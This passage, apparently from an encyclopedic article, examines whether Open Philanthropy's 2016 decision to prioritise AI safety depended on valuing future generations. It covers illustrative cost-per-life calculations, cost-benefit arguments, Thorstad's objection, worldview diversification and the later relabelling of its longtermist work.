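Concern for the future helped decide which problems Open Philanthropy looked at, because in 2014 it defined global catastrophic risks by their effect on humanity's very long-term course. Berger gave antibiotic resistance as an example of a growing public health problem that was unlikely to threaten civilisation, since humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940. He also expected others to work on it, but a funder who cared only about living people would have had less reason to give it lower priority because of its limited effect on civilisation.

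Berger also acknowledged that much of the case for the category depended on valuing future people. He estimated that natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes kill perhaps hundreds or thousands of people a year on average, far fewer than malaria does. But he wrote that even a very unlikely catastrophe could matter a great deal, depending on how much moral weight someone gives to future generations.

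Risks from new technology were different because Berger thought they might be much more likely. If his tentative figure of 1% or more over 50 to 100 years means a 1% chance that everyone would die, the average toll would be roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million living people a year, while malaria was killing about 430,000. Berger's "extreme harm" need not kill everyone, so this estimate errs on the high side. Even so, a funder could think these risks very important without counting anyone unborn. Such a funder would find it harder to judge whether money could reduce them.

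### The case from the next 20 years

Karnofsky's case in May 2016 rested mainly on what might happen by 2036, when most people alive in 2016 would still be living. It seems that someone who cares only about living people could accept it.

Concern for the far future still played some part. The announcement, published while Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell, limited the programme's focus to risks with the very highest stakes, "to the point of being potential global catastrophic risks". This returned to the 2014 definition and counted against work on automation, which could harm a great many living people without being a catastrophe in that sense.

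He had also written on GiveWell's blog in July 2014 that it was unclear whether placing an enormous value on the future, rather than just a large one, should lead to different actions. If he was right, the 2016 decision could not have depended on Bostrom's numbers, though it could still have depended on placing a large value on the future.

### A worked example

Karnofsky gave no figure for the chance of a catastrophe, or for how much a grant might reduce it. The figures below are therefore illustrative, except for the 10% forecast and the world's population in 2016.

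1. There is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a 5% chance that it then kills everyone. The overall risk is 0.5%, or 1 in 200.
2. Spending $1 billion on safety removes a thousandth of this risk, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 200,000.
3. With 7.4 billion people alive, that saves 37,000 lives on average.
4. Each life therefore costs about $27,000.

The cost falls to about $5,400 if preventing extinction counts as saving five populations instead of one, and to about $270 if it counts as saving 100.

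| Populations saved by preventing extinction | $1 billion removes 1/10,000 of the risk | $1 billion removes 1/1,000 | $1 billion removes 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (living people only) | $270,000 | $27,000 | $2,700 |
| 5 (Karnofsky's suggestion) | $54,000 | $5,400 | $540 |
| 100 | $2,700 | $270 | $27 |

Making the project ten times as effective lowers the price per life as much as making the multiplier ten times as large. Someone who counts only living people but thinks the money would remove a hundredth of the risk gets a price of $2,700 a life, and so does someone with a multiplier of 100 who thinks it would remove only a ten-thousandth. Both might make the same grant, and we could not tell from the grant which of them cared about the far future.

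Whether $27,000 is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, December 2016) used GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of a year of life for about $100. A young child who avoids dying of malaria might live another 50 to 60 years, so saving the child's life would cost about $5,000 to $6,000. Five years later, GiveWell's website put the cost at $3,000 to $5,000, according to *How to Do the Most Good* (Klein, 2021), an interview with Karnofsky for *The New York Times*.

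On these figures, the AI project does about a fifth as much good as bed nets if only living people count. It does about as much as bed nets with Karnofsky's multiplier, and 20 times as much with a multiplier of 100. If only living people count, the AI project looks slightly worse when we count years of life instead of lives, because an average person has fewer years left than a small child. If everyone alive had 40 years left on average, the AI project would cost about $680 per year of life, nearly seven times as much as bed nets.

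That result suggests the priority depended on valuing future people, but a different estimate of what safety research could achieve would change it. Counting only living people, the AI project would be as good as bed nets if $1 billion removed about half of 1% of the risk instead of a tenth of 1%. Nobody in 2016 could have known which figure was closer to the truth, because the uncertainty about what the research could achieve was large compared with the gap between a multiplier of 1 and a multiplier of 5.

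The size of the budget also matters. Karnofsky's rough impression was that causes like AI safety could absorb tens of millions of dollars a year before returns fell sharply, and that beyond that point ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. In the example, the first $100 million would then achieve half as much as the full $1 billion, saving 18,500 living people on average at about $5,400 each. An early funder could therefore have matched bed nets without counting future people. By September 2016, Open Philanthropy had given only about $7.5 million to the cause.

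Open Philanthropy could also fund a grant that did less good per dollar than bed nets. Karnofsky wrote that it roughly compared its grants with giving cash directly to poor people, and relied on intuition when it couldn't make that comparison. It also accepted weaker grants in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected. If bed nets did five times as much good per dollar as cash, a project that saved the lives of people already alive for $27,000 each would have been about as good as cash.

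So the example does not settle whether AI risk would have met Open Philanthropy's standard if future people were not counted. It does suggest that Bostrom's enormous numbers were unnecessary, since a multiplier of five was enough to close the gap with some of the best charities GiveWell had found.

### A cost-benefit case for governments

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the lives of people alive today are enough to justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a government puts a money value on preventing a death and pays for any measure that costs less than that per death prevented. US agencies use roughly $10 million.

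The AI project in the example passes this test easily, at $27,000 a life. It passes even if the US government counts only Americans. There were about 323 million Americans in 2016, and the project would save around 1,600 of them on average, at about $620,000 each. That is a sixteenth of what the government would pay to prevent a traffic death.

Shulman and Thornley also thought the longtermist argument would justify too much. If the future is worth astronomically more than the present, a government should reduce the risk of extinction even if its living citizens have to make extreme sacrifices, and no democracy could adopt such a policy. They thought voters could accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce the risk by almost as much.

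Shulman and Thornley consider what governments should spend taxes on, whereas Open Philanthropy had to decide where to donate. A rich country's government spends millions of dollars to save the life of one of its citizens, while a philanthropist willing to help anyone in the world can save a life for a few thousand. A project can therefore be an excellent use of taxes but a worse use of donations than bed nets. Karnofsky told Klein that Open Philanthropy had found it "surprisingly hard" to find anything better than GiveWell's top charities. Shulman and Thornley show that worrying about AI does not require longtermism, but they do not show that a donor should prioritise AI over malaria.

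### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has often criticised longtermism, questions whether the future is as valuable as longtermists think. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he pointed out that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to expect a long future.

A simple version of his model shows why. Suppose humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century, and each century that it survives is worth v. Surviving the present century is then worth

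v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. However dangerous the world is, removing all of this century's risk is worth v, one century of human life, because the same risk returns in the next century.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth five centuries. If each century contains about as many lives as the present population, preventing extinction is worth as much as saving five times the present population. Karnofsky did not defend his figure this way, but by Thorstad's reasoning, someone could care equally about every future person and still arrive at a similar number.

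Longtermists usually reply that the present danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this century, survival would be worth about 1,000 centuries, a multiplier of about 1,000. Thorstad thinks this reply needs much better support than it has, because the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time.

His objection therefore threatens a case for AI safety that relies on an enormous future, but has little effect on one that relies on living people or on a multiplier of five. In the online discussion *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, one participant similarly cited him as showing that people could doubt the astronomical estimates and still care a great deal about the next few generations. Thorstad has also argued against the idea that AI will rapidly make itself more intelligent. If he is right about that, AI is less dangerous, which weakens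 the case for AI safety whether or not it counts future people.

### Worldview diversification

In December 2016, seven months after announcing the AI priority, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as worldview diversification. It put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than letting a comparison of costs settle what to fund. By "worldview" he meant a set of very debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving.

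He illustrated the problem using campaigns to persuade companies to stop keeping hens in cages. Open Philanthropy estimated that these campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should then think the campaigns are 10,000 times as good as bed nets, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should think the campaigns are worthless. Very few positions in between make the two causes roughly equal, so a funder that trusted its best guess would put all its money into one of them.

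Karnofsky thought a large funder could do more good by dividing its money among worldviews. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one looks five times as good as each of the others, and ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Giving each worldview an equal share achieves 14 units of good, five from the best and one from each of the other nine, while putting everything into the best achieves ten.

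He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever got the money would spend some of it on what the others cared about. The rich person would give up at most half of the good they could have done by their own standards, and the others would gain far more by theirs.

Both arguments require the worldviews to be reasonably close in value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Some people had told him that the far future was the best bet even if there was a 99% chance that the arguments for it were mistaken, because it would matter so much if they were right. He disagreed, and considered the plausible worldviews to be "in the same ballpark" of expected value. Anyone who fully accepted the astronomical waste argument would have put all of Open Philanthropy's money into existential risk, so its grants for hen welfare and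 bed nets are good evidence that it did not fully accept the argument.

Diversification also makes it harder to rule out that the priority depended on valuing future people. A funder that reserves money for people who care about the far future will support AI safety even if people with other worldviews would reject it. In 2016 Karnofsky had no formula for dividing the money, and he had not worked out which worldviews he found most convincing. But he described each worldview as a mixture of beliefs about facts, morality and method. Someone might favour reducing catastrophic risks because they value future people, because they expect a disaster soon, or because they are comfortable acting on thin evidence.

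In January 2018, Open Philanthropy described a more formal plan, in which it would probably divide its capital into "buckets", with one for a long-termist perspective and one for a near-termist perspective. It expected that judging every grant by the same measure would in effect put all its resources behind a single worldview, which it wanted to avoid.

Separate standards can lead to inconsistent choices, as Sempere (2023) argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose near-termist staff will pay $5,000 to save a living person, and a project on AI accidents would save living people for $4,000 each. If the near-termists leave AI to the long-termists, and the long-termists reject the project because it does little for the far future, nobody funds it, even though it meets the near-termists' standard. The case for AI safety could then seem to depend on valuing the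 far future only because the near-termists had never considered it.

Coefficient Giving still divides its money between worldviews. *Worldview Diversification* lists four, one of which concerns global catastrophic risks, described as events that could cause extraordinary harm "or permanently curtail humanity's potential". Someone who cares only about living people can accept the part about extraordinary harm, but the quoted words come almost verbatim from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The organisation now thinks that many worldviews have no common scale of value, so a price per life would be the wrong way to choose between them.

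### Longtermism as a label

By 2021 Open Philanthropy was calling its AI work longtermist. That year Karnofsky announced that Berger would join him as co-chief executive and run Global Health and Wellbeing, while Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and other work on the very long-run future. Open Philanthropy tended to judge Global Health and Wellbeing grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing, and longtermist grants by how much they raised the chance of "a very long-lasting, positive future".

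Evidence that staff used that standard in 2016 would settle whether the priority depended on valuing the far future, but the announcement came five years later and does not show that they did. Karnofsky also did not say that the two sides disagreed about the value of future people. He dropped the name "near-termism" for Berger's side partly because it wrongly suggested that its staff did not value future generations. He put more emphasis on the evidence behind each side's work. Berger's teams relied more on track records and could expect recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some of the main assumptions behind the longtermist work might not become clear for decades.

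Karnofsky's writing from that year combines both kinds of reason. His "most important century" series argued that people alive today might see changes greater than any before or after, and Good Ventures presented the series as part of the worldview behind the longtermist team's grants. Such changes could worry a reader because of their effect on people living this century, but the claim that this century matters more than every later one means most to someone who also cares about the people in those later centuries.

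In his introduction to the 2021 interview, Klein said people came to worry about killer AI once they gave moral weight to all the human beings who might ever live. This was Klein's description, not Karnofsky's, and it fits Bostrom's essay better than the 2016 announcement.

Open Philanthropy changed the label again in 2023, returning to an older term. By the end of September, it was recruiting for its "Global Catastrophic Risks" teams (Coefficient Giving, *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2023). In the job advertisement, Open Philanthropy noted that the team had formerly been the Longtermism team but did not explain the change. It described the team's aim as making events that "might cause major harm on a global scale" less likely, a definition that no longer mentioned the far future.

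Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team, wrote in *EA and Longtermism* (2023) that prioritising this work no longer depended on longtermism. She argued that if a disaster was plausible and close, people had reason enough to prevent it because they and everyone they loved might die. This was her personal view, not Open Philanthropy's position.

Zabel, a senior member of staff, argued that the case for AI safety had once depended more on future people than it did by 2023. In earlier years the risks had seemed less likely to arrive soon, or at all, so longtermist views were more likely to have been decisive for people who prioritised those risks. Zabel gave several reasons for the change, above all progress in AI. This is relevant to the 2016 decision, but it concerns a whole community and doesn't tell us what Karnofsky would have decided if he had not valued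 the far future.

Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, guessed that worries about longtermism's public image explained almost all of the shift to the new label, at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere. He thought it would be somewhat deceptive to change the label without changing the motive. Zabel replied in the discussion that followed, *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, that the change was mostly not about public relations. Zabel had circulated a draft of the argument in the summer of 2022, and had come to favour the new term more as AI seemed likely to arrive sooner.

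In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI, dropping the word "risks". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) said that some people had wrongly thought the organisation opposed technology, and that it wanted room to fund work on achieving AI's greatest benefits. The organisation's priorities stayed the same. The update gave three reasons for still concentrating on catastrophes: markets neglect safety, competition discourages companies from investing in it, and governments respond slowly. All three reasons would also apply to a funder who cared only about people alive today.

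### Would living people be enough?

Barnes also raised a dilemma for anyone who says that AI safety does not need longtermism. If AI safety work saves living people more cheaply than health charities do, a donor who counts only living people has no reason to give to health charities, and no longer needs worldview diversification to explain funding AI safety. If it does not, the new label hides the real reason for the priority. Barnes suspected that someone who ignored the far future would do better to help farm animals or living people directly, though he had not done the calculation.

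Several people disagreed with him in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. One worked for an organisation whose rough calculations suggested that preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even over the next ten years, although the calculations did not yet include animals. Another worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist. Their replies show that people can reach the priority without longtermism, but don't establish that it was the best use of a donor's money in 2016, when transformative AI seemed much further away.

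The two outlooks also disagree about some projects. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction for people alive today, but may be far less bad for the long-term future if the survivors rebuild. A shelter for a few thousand survivors is therefore worth very little to someone who counts only living people, but may be worth a great deal to someone who also counts future generations.

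A participant in the same discussion pointed out a larger disagreement, over how soon AI should arrive. Someone who cares only about living people might want it sooner, because advanced AI could make their lives vastly better or longer. About 57 million people died in 2016, or 0.8% of the world's population. If safe AI could have prevented nearly all of those deaths, having it a year earlier would have saved more living people on average than removing the 0.5% risk of extinction in the worked example. This relies on an extreme assumption about what AI can do, as does the claim that it could kill everyone. Counting future people reverses the conclusion, because most of them would lose very little if AI arrived a year later but would never live if it killed everyone.
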